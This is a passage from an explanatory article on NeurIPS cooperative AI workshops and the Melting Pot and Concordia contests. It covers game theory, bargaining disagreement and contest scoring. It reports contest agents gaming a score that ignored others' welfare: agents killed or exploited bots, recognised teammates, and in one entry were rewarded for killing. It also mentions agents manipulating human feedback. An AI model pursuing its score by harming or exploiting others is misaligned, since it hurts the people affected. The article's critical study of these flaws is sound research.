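# Cooperative AI workshops and contests at NeurIPS, 2020 to 2024

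## The idea of cooperative AI and the workshops of 2020 and 2021

Cooperative AI is AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference, hosted workshops on the subject in 2020 and 2021 and contests in 2023 and 2024. A NeurIPS workshop is a short meeting on one topic. Researchers apply to run it, invite the speakers and choose the papers, which are often early versions that can still be published elsewhere. In a NeurIPS contest, the organisers set a task and a scoring rule, and teams submit programs designed to score well.

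The field takes its basic vocabulary from game theory. In a common-interest game all players want the same outcome and only have to coordinate, like two people carrying a sofa through a door. In a mixed-motive game the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, so gains from cooperation exist but are hard to reach. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time (A's payoff comes first):

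| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other does. So both defect and get 1 point each, when both could have had 3. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by changing strategy alone. It is not Pareto-optimal, because another outcome would make both better off. A game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if all act selfishly, is called a social dilemma. Researchers often study such games with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each guided by rewards.

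Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, set out the agenda and named four capabilities that cooperation needs. They illustrated them with self-driving cars:

- **Understanding** of what others believe, want and can do. Has the pedestrian looking at a phone noticed the car?
- **Communication**, including the problems of mistrust and deception. Can the car follow a police officer's wave, or warn the cars behind it of debris?
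- **Commitment**. One driver will make room for another to cross the lane only if the other can credibly promise to keep moving and not stay there.
- **Institutions**, from informal norms to legal systems. A well-set congestion charge could leave drivers as a group better off.

Dafoe and colleagues expected much of the research to deal with common-interest problems. They also wanted work on mixed motives, because that is where trust, deception and commitment become difficult.

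### The 2020 workshop

Dafoe and colleagues prepared their paper for the first Cooperative AI workshop, held online on 12 December 2020. The conference's record, NeurIPS's *Workshop* (2020), lists nine organisers. Four of them, Thore Graepel, Allan Dafoe, Kate Larson and Yoram Bachrach, also co-wrote the paper. The other five were Dario Amodei, Vincent Conitzer, Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz and Sarit Kraus. The sponsors were the AI company DeepMind, the Partnership on AI (a nonprofit with members from industry, universities and civil society) and the Knowledge 4 All Foundation, a British machine learning nonprofit.

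The organisers mostly asked how to build machines that can cooperate, and how machine learning could help populations of people and machines to do so. In the fuller version of their call, on the Cooperative AI website, they also wanted research on the downsides of cooperative skills, "such as exclusion, collusion, and coercion". For example, firms that cooperate well with each other can fix prices, and an agent that can make credible promises can usually make credible threats too. Concern about harm was therefore present from the start, but it was marginal, since none of the ten topics that the organisers suggested for papers was about it.

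Two of the invited talks went beyond the design of individual agents. Hadfield, a professor of law and strategic management at the University of Toronto, spoke on what she called the normative infrastructure of cooperation. A standard remedy for the prisoner's dilemma is to repeat it, so that each player can cooperate for as long as the other does. Hadfield argued that such reciprocity cannot explain how extensively humans cooperate, even when combined with people's preferences, incentives to coordinate and two-sided commitments. In her view, cooperation on that scale depends on rules that third parties enforce, with members of the group joining in to punish someone who has broken its norms. If she is right, researchers who train agents in pairs leave out something essential. They would need to build training environments with rules and enforcement, where agents can learn to take part in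 both. None of the three papers examined below has anything like this.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, distinguished playing a game well from designing its rules. Suppose an outsider fines each defector in the table above 2 points. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and −1 by defecting. Cooperating is best either way, even though neither player has become more skilled. Economists call designing rules in this way "mechanism design". Fearon thought it was fairly clear how AI could help agents reach good outcomes within given rules, but less clear how it could help write the rules, and he asked whether there could be "an AI of constitutional design".

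The workshop accepted 26 papers. (The list now on the Cooperative AI website omits two of them, *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* and *Modeling collaborative work in human computation*.) Four papers had spotlight talks, and the same four won the Best Paper Awards: *Too many cooks*, *Learning Social Learning*, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* and *Watch-And-Help*. The topics of the others included bidding in bridge, the board game Diplomacy and voting in the Israeli parliament. Several dealt with how a machine can infer what a person wants, a problem that arises even with only one machine and one person.

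### Two papers from 2020

The best documented of the prize-winners, *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), is about coordination without conflict. It uses small grid-world kitchens, modelled on the video game *Overcooked*, in which agents chop ingredients, plate them and deliver the dish. The agents all see the whole kitchen and share one reward, but they cannot talk to each other and have never trained together, so each has to work out from the others' movements who is doing what.

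Their method, Bayesian Delegation, has each agent keep a probability for every possible allocation of agents to sub-tasks. With two agents and two sub-tasks there are four allocations: two in which the agents split the work and two in which they join forces on the same sub-task. After each move the agent updates by Bayes' rule:

P(allocation | history) ∝ P(allocation) × ∏ₜ P(actions at time t | state at time t, allocation)

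An action counts as likely under an allocation if it brings the agent's assigned sub-task closer to completion. The likelihood is proportional to exp(β·Q), where Q is the expected future reward of the action for that sub-task, and a higher β assumes that the other agents act closer to perfectly. If a cook walks towards the lettuce, allocations in which that cook chops lettuce become more probable. The starting probabilities favour sub-tasks that take little time and rule out any that cannot begin yet.

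The agent then acts on the most probable allocation. If it has a sub-task to itself, it predicts the others' movements with a simple model and plans around them. If it shares a sub-task, it plans as if a central planner controlled every agent involved, then carries out its own part of that plan. As a result, agents on opposite sides of a counter pass food across it without being programmed to do so.

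Wang and colleagues ran three recipes in three kitchens, with 20 random seeds and a limit of 100 time steps, and compared the method with four simpler agents. In these runs all the agents in a kitchen were of the same type:

| Agent | How it works | Steps, two agents | Steps, three agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian Delegation | Informed starting beliefs, updated | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Fixed Beliefs | Same starting beliefs, never updated | 37.6 | 41.3 |
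| Uniform Priors | All allocations equally likely at first, updated | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| Divide and Conquer | Never puts two agents on one sub-task | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Greedy | Takes its own quickest sub-task, ignores the others | 71.1 | 75.9 |

With two agents, most of the advantage over Uniform Priors comes from sensible starting beliefs. Fixed Beliefs, which learns nothing about its partner, is only about two steps slower than the full method. Learning matters more with three cooks, where the gap grows to almost seven steps. It also matters for salad in a kitchen with a full divider, because neither cook can do every step alone and there are three possible orders of assembly. Agents that do not learn must choose the same order by chance, and they often get stuck with each holding something the other needs.

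The result for unfamiliar partners is weaker than the headline claim. When paired with agents of other types, Bayesian Delegation averaged 48.3 steps and Uniform Priors 48.8, which is practically a tie given standard errors of about 0.8 each. In a separate test, 45 people watched six short scenes and judged which sub-task each agent was working on. Bayesian Delegation's inferences matched their judgements better than those of any of the four alternatives.

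Wang and colleagues also supplied the list of sub-tasks in advance. Standard reinforcement learning on a complete recipe never succeeded within their computing budget. Because the cooks share one reward, no cook can gain by letting the others do the work.

That temptation is central to an experiment with human players in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), which the 2020 workshop also accepted. Six people each start with 40 units of experimental money, and in each of ten rounds they each pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common pot. If the pot reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses it all. If everyone pays 2 every round, the pot reaches 120 and each player keeps 20. A player who pays nothing can keep 40, but only if the other five pay an average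 of 24 each. If nobody pays, each can expect to keep 4 on average.

Domingos and colleagues let some participants choose one of five agents to play for them. Three of the agents contributed the same amount every round (0, 2 or 4). A fourth contributed only if the other five players had together contributed no more than 10 in the previous round, and the fifth only if they had contributed at least 10. Participants saw the agents labelled only with neutral letters. In another treatment, participants set the agent's first contribution, a threshold, and how much it would contribute when the others were above, at or below that threshold. In both treatments, participants made one decision before the game and could not change it.

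Eight of 12 all-human groups (66.7%) reached the target, as did 13 of 15 groups with chosen agents (87%) and 7 of 8 with customised agents (87.5%). This is weak evidence of a difference. Two more successes would have brought the all-human rate to 83%, and a Fisher exact test comparing the all-human and chosen-agent groups gives a p-value of about 0.36. The all-human groups also came from an earlier experiment, so they were not randomly assigned alongside the others.

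Even if the effect is real, the agents themselves may contribute little to it. Domingos and colleagues say that people who must fix a plan in advance have to think about where it leads, and they cannot later abandon it out of anger or fear of betrayal. This is what the agenda paper calls commitment. The experiment did not include a group of people who wrote down a binding plan without an agent, which would have been a useful comparison.

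The gain also disappeared when people played alongside agents instead of delegating to them. In 16 mixed groups of three people and three agents, Domingos and colleagues used agents taken from successful groups in the customising treatment, hoping they would nudge the humans towards cooperation. The reported counts of participants imply that 11 of the 16 groups succeeded, about the same rate as for humans alone. In the groups that failed, 80% of the people thought the humans had contributed more, though the agents had contributed very slightly more. Most participants who had delegated would rather play for themselves next time.

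### The foundation and the 2021 workshop

The first workshop was held before the Cooperative AI Foundation existed. Dafoe and colleagues (2021) announced the new charity on 4 May 2021 in *Cooperative AI*, a comment in *Nature* that argued that scientists need to reconceive AI as "deeply social". The foundation began with a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit concerned with the quality of life of future generations. The foundation's mission was to support research that improves the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all. Cooperative intelligence here means an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and with many partners.

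The foundation named Dafoe, Horvitz, Hadfield, Amodei and Ruairi Donnelly as prospective trustees. All but Donnelly had organised the 2020 workshop, the first in the series. The foundation gave the organisers money to continue the series.

It sponsored the second workshop, held online on 14 December 2021, together with DeepMind and the Schwartz Reisman Institute, which Hadfield directed at Toronto. The organisers were all new: Edward Hughes, Natasha Jaques, Jakob Foerster, Kalesha Bullard and Noam Brown. But Hughes was an author of the agenda paper, and Jaques had moderated the question sessions in 2020. Dafoe returned as a panellist and Hadfield as the closing speaker.

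In their call for the 2021 Cooperative AI workshop, the organisers divided the subject into two problems. The first, which arises in the prisoner's dilemma, was how to give AI systems an incentive to cooperate and how to build systems whose behaviour encourages others to cooperate. The second was how to coordinate once everyone wants to, which still takes shared conventions, a common language and a division of labour. Their example was zero-shot coordination, in which an agent has to work with partners it never met during training or design. This is a case of zero-shot generalisation, which also covers new situations. The 2021 call did not repeat the 2020 request for work on exclusion, collusion and coercion.

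The organisers also ran a mentorship scheme that matched PhD students in their first three years with senior researchers who would comment on a paper before submission. Students from under-represented groups had priority if there were too few mentors.

The second workshop accepted 35 papers. On the Cooperative AI (2021) page for the event, four of them appear as best papers, and again the same four had the spotlight talks:

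- *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*
- *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*
- *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by a technique called mean field control
- *Public Information Representation for Adversarial Team Games*

Judging by their titles, the prize-winning papers of both years tend to be about agents on the same side, the half of the field that Dafoe and colleagues had expected to do well anyway. A few other papers in 2021 dealt with harm, which was not a topic in the call for papers. One examined agents' incentives to manipulate human feedback, and another examined the regulation of disinformation on social media.

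### When cooperative agents disagree

Of the papers accepted in 2021, *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), which Dafoe co-wrote, most strongly challenged the idea that building cooperative agents is enough. Stastny and colleagues pointed out that the social dilemmas in most experiments have a single obvious way to cooperate, while real negotiations often have several, and the parties prefer different ones. They call a game a bargaining problem when it has more than one Pareto-optimal equilibrium and the players disagree about which is best.

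Their smallest example is a lopsided version of "Bach or Stravinsky", in which two people want to go to the same concert but prefer different composers. Both get 0 if they go to different ones. The outcomes look like this under three standard ways of measuring the welfare of a group:

| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Lower payoff | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both choose Bach | 4, 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
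| Both choose Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Both follow a fair coin | 3, 1.5 (expected) | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

Maximising the total payoff leads to Bach, maximising the worse-off player's payoff leads to Stravinsky, and maximising the product of the payoffs, a measure that goes back to John Nash, leads to the coin flip. All three standards are impartial between the players. But if one company trains its agent to maximise the total and another trains its agent to protect the worse-off player, the agents go to different concerts and get nothing, even though neither is selfish. The difficulty shrinks in a symmetric game because every impartial standard leads to the fair coin.

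Stastny and colleagues tested this with two learning methods designed to produce cooperation. In one, LOLA, an agent takes into account how its own behaviour will change what its partner learns. In the other, a form of tit-for-tat, the agent follows a policy that maximises a chosen measure of welfare and switches to punishment when it detects defection. They compared agents that had trained together (self-play) with agents that had trained separately (cross-play).

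In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting grid game with the same structure, agents typically cooperated even in cross-play. In the repeated concert game and a bargaining version of the coin game, cross-play scores fell slightly when both agents used the same welfare measure and sharply when they used different ones. In the coin game, the tit-for-tat agent sometimes made the outcome worse because it mistook a partner with a different welfare measure for a defector and punished it.

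Their remedy is an agent that accepts a set of welfare measures instead of one. When its partner departs from the expected behaviour, the agent first checks whether the partner is following a different measure. If so, it picks a measure again at random from its own set. It punishes only real defection. In the concert game, coordination then failed only when the two agents' sets had no measure in common.

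This flexibility puts an agent at a disadvantage against a stubborn one. If an agent that accepts either the total or a more equal split faces one that accepts only the equal split, they will always end up with the equal split. Every designer therefore has a reason to make their own agent stubborn and hope the others are flexible, but if they all do so, the original failure returns. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off as fundamental, and their method does not remove it. Disagreement should also be harder to resolve outside their set-up, which had only two players, who knew each other's rewards, and a list of welfare measures that the researchers wrote by hand.

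In 2021 Stastny and colleagues described a failure that appears only when separately trained systems interact, even though each is reasonable by its own standard. The field therefore seems to have been studying the dangers of many systems interacting alongside its early work on building cooperative agents.

### The gap in 2022

The series then stopped. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conference's preliminary list of accepted workshops, and none is on cooperative AI. It is unclear from the list whether anyone proposed one. The chairs had room for 63 of 106 proposals and remarked on how many strong ones came from reinforcement learning, the area closest to cooperative AI, so a rejection is as plausible as a decision not to apply. The foundation has also run online seminars, which don't need a conference slot. Cooperative AI returned to NeurIPS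 in 2023 as a contest.

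## The Melting Pot Contest of 2023

The Cooperative AI Foundation ran the contest with researchers from Google DeepMind and MIT. AIcrowd, a Swiss company that hosts machine learning competitions, handled the entries. Teams could submit agents from 31 August to 18 November 2023, and the organisers presented the results at NeurIPS on 15 December. They offered $10,000 in prizes, half of it for first place. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023* page, they also offered up to $50,000 in computing credits and $10,000 in travel grants for researchers from underrepresented groups. Three of the four advisers had organised one of the earlier workshops: Vincent Conitzer in 2020, and Jakob Foerster and Natasha Jaques in 2021.

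Each workshop paper had used its own games. Wang and colleagues tested their agents in kitchen games and Stastny and colleagues used a concert game, so nobody could tell which method led to better cooperation. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' report, states that previous contests had covered single skills such as negotiation and teamwork. The field still lacked a general benchmark for learning agents in mixed-motive games. The foundation hoped that a shared test would also help researchers agree on how to measure cooperation.

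### What the contest was meant to measure

The organisers wanted to measure cooperative intelligence, which the foundation had been set up to improve. They adapted an older definition of intelligence as success at reaching goals in many environments, adding the condition that the agent must promote social welfare as it does so. By this definition, an agent fails if it either takes everything for itself or gives everything away.

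Cooperative skills are dual-use, as with promises and threats, so the organisers aimed for differential progress, meaning advances in abilities that help cooperation more than they help coercion, deception or other harmful uses. Trivedi and colleagues qualified this aim with "to the extent that this is possible". It is hard to achieve in a contest because the scoring has to separate agents that are good at cooperating from agents that are simply good at the game.

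### The four games

The contest used Melting Pot, a suite of small video-game worlds that Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues introduced at DeepMind in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). In Melting Pot, a substrate is a world and its rules. The agents under test are the focal population, and the agents they meet are the background population, or "bots". A scenario combines a substrate with particular bots and sets how many focal agents and bots take part. Contestants could train on the substrates as much as they liked, but their agents first met the final bots in the test and could not learn during it. The contest therefore tested zero-shot generalisation to new partners in a familiar world.

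By 2022 the suite had more than 50 substrates. The organisers chose four, whose rules Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, describe in full:

| Substrate | Players | Source of reward | Source of conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Meetings between pairs of players | Defecting pays more than cooperating |
| Clean Up | 7 | Eating apples | Apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean the river |
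| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Eating ripe berries | Players prefer different colours, and planting takes time away from eating |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Owning painted walls | Players can break into each other's rooms |

In the first game, players collect green "cooperate" items and red "defect" items. When one player zaps another, both receive rewards based on the mix of items each carries. Two pure cooperators get 3 each, two pure defectors get 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Everyone starts with one item of each colour, so a player who picks up three green items counts as 80% cooperative.

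Allelopathic Harvest is closer to the bargaining problems of Stastny and colleagues. The field has 348 plants, initially divided equally among three colours, and a berry's chance of ripening is proportional to the number of plants of its colour. If the players replant the whole field in one colour, each berry ripens three times as fast, so everyone should gain. But they disagree about which colour to plant, because half the players get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half prefer green.

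Territory: Rooms gives each player a separate room, so there is an obvious way to divide the territory peacefully. But two hits from a player's beam can permanently destroy a wall or remove another player for the rest of the episode.

### Playing with strangers

The designers trained the bots with reinforcement learning. They decided how each bot should behave and wrote a reward to encourage that behaviour, using information that the contestants' agents did not get. For more complicated behaviour, they trained several simple skills and combined them with short rules in code. One Clean Up bot, for example, cleans only while other players are cleaning. The designers then watched each bot play 10 to 30 episodes with other bots and rejected it if it did not behave as intended.

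Some scenarios were in resident mode, where the focal agents are the majority, and others in visitor mode, where they are the minority. Leibo and colleagues explain the reason for testing both with the example of a self-driving car maker, who cannot know whether its cars will be rare or common on the roads. Some habits, such as taking too much of a shared resource, do little harm when one agent has them but a lot when many do. In one resident scenario of Clean Up, four focal agents play with three bots that never clean. In one visitor scenario, three focal agents join four bots that always clean.

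### The score

The contest ranked teams by focal per-capita return, the average reward of the focal agents:

R̄ = (1/m) × Σᵢ cᵢ · E[Rᵢ]

The sum runs over all the players in a scenario. Rᵢ is the total reward of player i in an episode, and E[Rᵢ] is its expected value. The variable cᵢ is 1 if player i is a focal agent and 0 if it is a bot, and m is the number of focal agents. Trivedi and colleagues defined an entry's cooperative intelligence as the average of R̄ over the test scenarios.

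The organisers defined social welfare as the sum of everyone's returns, w = Σᵢ Rᵢ, including the bots'. They chose the sum for simplicity and acknowledged alternatives such as Nash's product. Welfare was not part of the score and affected only the choice of scenarios. The organisers kept to those in which an agent can achieve its goals while promoting welfare, though it does not have to promote welfare to achieve them.

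An invented example makes the gap plain. Two focal agents play with one bot and can either shut it out or share with it:

| Outcome (invented) | Focal agents | Bot | Contest score | Total welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They shut the bot out | 10, 10 | 0 | **10** | 20 |
| All three share | 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | **24** |

The first outcome has the higher contest score, although the second has higher total welfare. The two measures also rank outcomes differently in one of the contest's public scenarios, in which a single focal agent visits seven bots that always try to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting against a pure cooperator earns the agent 5 points instead of 3 but lowers the pair's total from 6 to 5. Agapiou and colleagues wrote in 2022 that unconditional defection brings the highest reward in this scenario.

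Agapiou and colleagues left total welfare out of the full suite's main score because it is always zero in purely competitive games. None of the contest's four games is purely competitive, but ranking by total welfare alone would have rewarded agents for letting themselves be exploited. Against a bot that always defects, a pure cooperator gets 0 and the bot gets 5, for a total of 5, whereas mutual defection gives a total of 2. The organisers wanted agents that were "not too exploitable", so a good score needs to include an agent's own payoff as well as total welfare.

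To make the games comparable, the organisers rescaled each result:

score = (R̄ − worst baseline) / (best baseline − worst baseline)

The baselines were the agents that Agapiou and colleagues had tested, so a score of 0 matched the worst of them and 1.0 matched the best. AIcrowd told contestants that the final score was averaged over the scenarios in each substrate, then over the four substrates. Scores could go above 1, so an excellent score on one substrate could make up for bad scores on several others. A team that scored 2.6 on one substrate and 0.6 on each of the other three (again, invented numbers) would average 1.1.

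### The phases and the entries

More than 600 people in over 100 teams took part, though only 73 teams submitted agents in the first phase:

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Above the best baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice generalisation | 12 held-out | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final evaluation | All 51 held-out | 80 | 23 | 8 |

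The 12 practice scenarios were a random sample of the 51 used in the final test. For ten days, teams could see their scores on these 12 and adjust their agents, but they could not see the bots. Almost a quarter of the final test was therefore not entirely new to the teams.

A hand-written program won. AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* let teams design agents however they liked, and the winning team, Marlshmallows, used no learning at all. It wrote separate rules for each game, watched the results and made corrections. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes them:

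- **Territory: Rooms.** Each agent begins by turning and firing its paint beam in a fixed pattern. A neighbour that does not do the same must be a bot. From step 70 the agents break through walls to take land that is unclaimed or belongs to bots. They attack any bots they can reach and take advantage of the delay before a bot can fire again.
- **Clean Up.** The agents line up along the west wall. At step 35 the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others only pick apples. One cleaner switches to apples after seeing at least two other players in the water, the other after seeing at least three.
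- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** The agents prefer defect items and take cooperate items only when they see no others. Once they have two of either colour, they interact with the nearest available player.
- **Allelopathic Harvest.** The agents eat the nearest ripe berry. If there is none, they replant other berries red, and they zap green players who come within range.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the winning entry's agents defected whenever they could find the items to do so, which scores badly even when they meet each other. By the payoffs above, two agents that have each picked up two defect items get about 1.7 points each, while two agents with two cooperate items each would get about 2.7. This is consistent with Trivedi and colleagues' finding that the game was one of the winner's weakest.

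Another leading team, monkey_king, also wrote rules by hand, but its agents looked for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and switched to defection only after repeated defections by others.

Among the learned entries, Tess-v1 relied on reward shaping, adding rewards during training to encourage useful behaviour. In Clean Up, whenever any agent ate an apple, the agents that had recently cleaned also got a reward. In Territory, the team gave its agents a reward of 0.75 for capturing a wall and 1 for killing another player. MeltingTeam used standard learning algorithms, with an extra layer that rescales rewards so that the same settings work in different games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it rewarded only mutual cooperation. The team thought its agents should ideally cooperate with each other and defect against the bots, but they could not easily distinguish the two using the images. The team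 rookie trained its agents on the sum of their rewards and added some hand-written strategy. In Territory, its agents also recognised each other by how they painted their walls at the start.

### High scores at the bots' expense

After the contest, Trivedi and colleagues examined how the bots had fared alongside the top 12 entries. Teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low ones, and the problem was worst with hand-written policies. One video from Territory matches the first row of the invented example: two focal agents kill the only bot and then share the land.

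Recognising their own side did not always lead agents to do such obvious harm. In one Clean Up scenario, the bots start to clean if a focal agent does. Some focal agents lined up to identify each other, cleaned just enough to start the bots cleaning, and then left them to it while they ate apples for the rest of the episode. The organisers did not consider this necessarily anti-social.

The results were also uneven, with the top two teams doing extremely well in a few games and very badly in others. Although the ranking did not quite measure cooperative intelligence, it was reliable. The teams' 95% confidence intervals hardly overlapped, and the order stayed the same when the organisers left out the best and worst quarters of the episodes.

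In a 2021 paper, Leibo and colleagues had suggested and tried a suitable check, which was to measure the bots' returns as a sign of how agents might affect people. The bots generally earned higher returns alongside agents that had shared rewards during training than alongside selfish agents. Although four of the paper's authors helped to organise the contest, it ranked teams by focal return alone.

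Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons. They had assumed that learned agents would not exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, and they had not considered hand-written programs. They thought that ranking teams separately on each substrate would have prevented anyone from winning by doing well in only a few games, and that the final scenarios may have been too similar to the public ones. Finally, they wrote that using several measures of social welfare would have better discouraged anti-social behaviour and supported differential progress. They planned to apply these lessons in a successor contest with language-model agents the following year.

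I think the last lesson is the most important, because the first puts too much blame on hand-coding. Tess-v1 rewarded its learning agents for killing, and MeltingTeam would have liked to train agents that defected against outsiders. Both were responding sensibly to a score that ignored what happened to the bots. A ban on hand-written policies would have left that incentive in place.

The organisers nevertheless called the contest a success because several entries beat the baselines, the contest drew a wide range of participants, and the analysis taught them how to evaluate cooperation better. The first reason is weak evidence of progress in cooperation. Besides the trouble with the score, the baselines were a modest target, since Agapiou and colleagues had presented them as a rough guide to what off-the-shelf methods can do without careful tuning. Even so, 15 of the 23 finalists fell short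 of them. The second reason is sound, and the third is the strongest. In the conference programme, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues had said that an overarching goal of the *Melting Pot Contest* was to see what kinds of solutions the current definitions of cooperative intelligence lead to. The contest met that goal, though the results reflected poorly on the definition they had used for scoring.

### Work since 2025

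In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the entries. All five authors had also worked on the contest report. They used labels for what each scenario demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention, and kept the seven demands that were distinct and were associated with lower scores. For each entry, they then estimated the chance θⱼ of meeting each demand j, and a "base chance" ρ. The expected score in a scenario is the product of seven factors, one for each demand, with θⱼ used where the demand is present and ρ where it is absent.

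Higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, while some lower-scoring ones did better at reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues concluded that the leaders may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation was not rewarded, but acknowledged that a high base chance can reflect general competence. Some demands occurred in only a few scenarios, and for several entries the model predicted scores poorly. The analysis relied on focal returns, so it could not show whether entries harmed the bots. The results support the organisers' suspicion, but the bots' own returns are more direct evidence.

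Other researchers still use games from the suite, usually a few at a time. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) used six, five for training and one for testing. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) used four, chosen according to how much earlier models' scores had varied. Results from such different selections are hard to compare, a problem the contest was supposed to solve.

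Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), including Leibo, pointed out in *OpenSocialJax* that another limitation of Melting Pot is that it is not designed to vary the hidden rules of its worlds. Fixed rules also made it practical to write a winning program by hand. In their version of Clean Up, agents have to discover which combinations of tools remove which kinds of waste, and there are more than 57 million possible sets of rules. Each set stays the same for five trials so agents can learn from experience.

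Guo and colleagues tested eight recent language models in teams of five copies. Most improved after the first trial, but in nearly every case fewer and fewer agents then did the cleaning. In a companion game about a shared orchard, every team eventually ate the last apple, after which nothing could grow back.

They also put five different models together. In Clean Up, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning after it noticed that others did not, and the models that cleaned least gained most. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself. The exact differences between models are uncertain because each game had only three sampled sets of rules. Still, if Claude had been the focal agent under the 2023 scoring, its low return would have hurt its score, and it would have received no credit for the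 apples that its cleaning provided for the others.

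## The Concordia Contest of 2024

In 2024 the organisers replaced agents trained inside small video games with agents built on language models. The NeurIPS abstract for *The Concordia Contest* predicted that many more people would use personal agents of this kind, and that the agents' ability to cooperate with all sorts of people and machines would soon be critically important. Language also brought in skills such as negotiating and keeping promises, which hardly arise when players can only move about and zap each other.

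The Cooperative AI Foundation ran the contest with researchers from Google DeepMind, MIT, the University of California, Berkeley, and University College London. The prize money was again $10,000. *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), an announcement from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, advertised a warm-up hackathon on 6–8 September, which the foundation ran with the AI safety organisation Apart Research and which had a $2,000 prize pool. The development phase then lasted until 15 November, two weeks past the date first given in the foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* call. In the foundation's March 2025 post *Concordia Contest*, the organisers said their primary goal had been to build a community of researchers who work on cooperation among language models, and that producing better agents had been secondary.

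### How Concordia works

Concordia is an open-source library that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023). They took the idea from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, in which players say what their characters attempt and a game master decides what happens. In Concordia, language models play both the characters and the game master. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) describes the cycle:

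1. The game master sends an agent an observation in plain English.
2. The agent replies with a sentence or two on what it wants to do or say.
3. The game master checks that the attempt is valid, decides the outcome and writes a statement of what happened.
4. The game master updates any quantities it tracks and sends out new observations.

An agent can attempt any action it can describe, but saying that a strike succeeded does not make it succeed. The designer of a world can leave the outcome to the game master's language model or constrain it with ordinary code.

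Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, the organisers' report, write an agent's policy as

π = LLM(f(o))

where o is the observation and LLM is the language model. Contestants supplied only f, the "scaffolding", which is the code that turns an observation into a prompt. It could store memories, do arithmetic, or make the model consider what the others want before it answers. Every entry ran on the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the organisers capped the number of times an agent could call it at each step. Teams with more money therefore could not win by using a bigger model, and differences in score had to come from the scaffolding or from chance.

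Each team submitted a single agent for all the games, whereas Marlshmallows had won in 2023 with a separate set of rules for each game. The organisers also gave each copy of an agent its own memories, personality and social position, which the agent's designers could not know in advance. They called this a "veil of ignorance", after John Rawls's thought experiment about choosing the rules of a society without knowing one's place in it.

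### Five social worlds

The contest used five substrates:

| Substrate | What the agents do | Where their interests conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pub Coordination | Friends choose which pub to go to, and some pubs close unexpectedly | They want to be together but prefer different pubs |
| Haggling | Fruit merchants bargain over prices | Both gain from a deal, but each wants a better price |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike for higher wages | A worker who stays on the job earns wages while the others strike |
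| State Formation | Elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Each village must contribute, and the elders must satisfy their own people |
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play small games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Depends on the game |

One haggling session shows how agents' conversations determine their payoffs. Maeve Parsnipvale, a seller played by an entry called shuqing_bossy, has some bruised apples that Linnea is thinking of buying. Maeve suggests that they would make a delicious pie. She says she paid two coins for each apple and offers to sell them for one and a half each. Linnea thinks one coin is enough. Maeve replies that this is a bit low and proposes one and a quarter, and they eventually make a deal. After the game master settles the outcome, a program that is also based on a language model gives each agent a numerical score.

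Suppose an apple is worth 1 coin to Maeve and 2 coins to Linnea (invented values). At a price of 1.25, Maeve gains 0.25 and Linnea gains 0.75. If they fail to agree, neither gains anything. Any price between 1 and 2 is better for both than no deal, so haggling tests cooperation.

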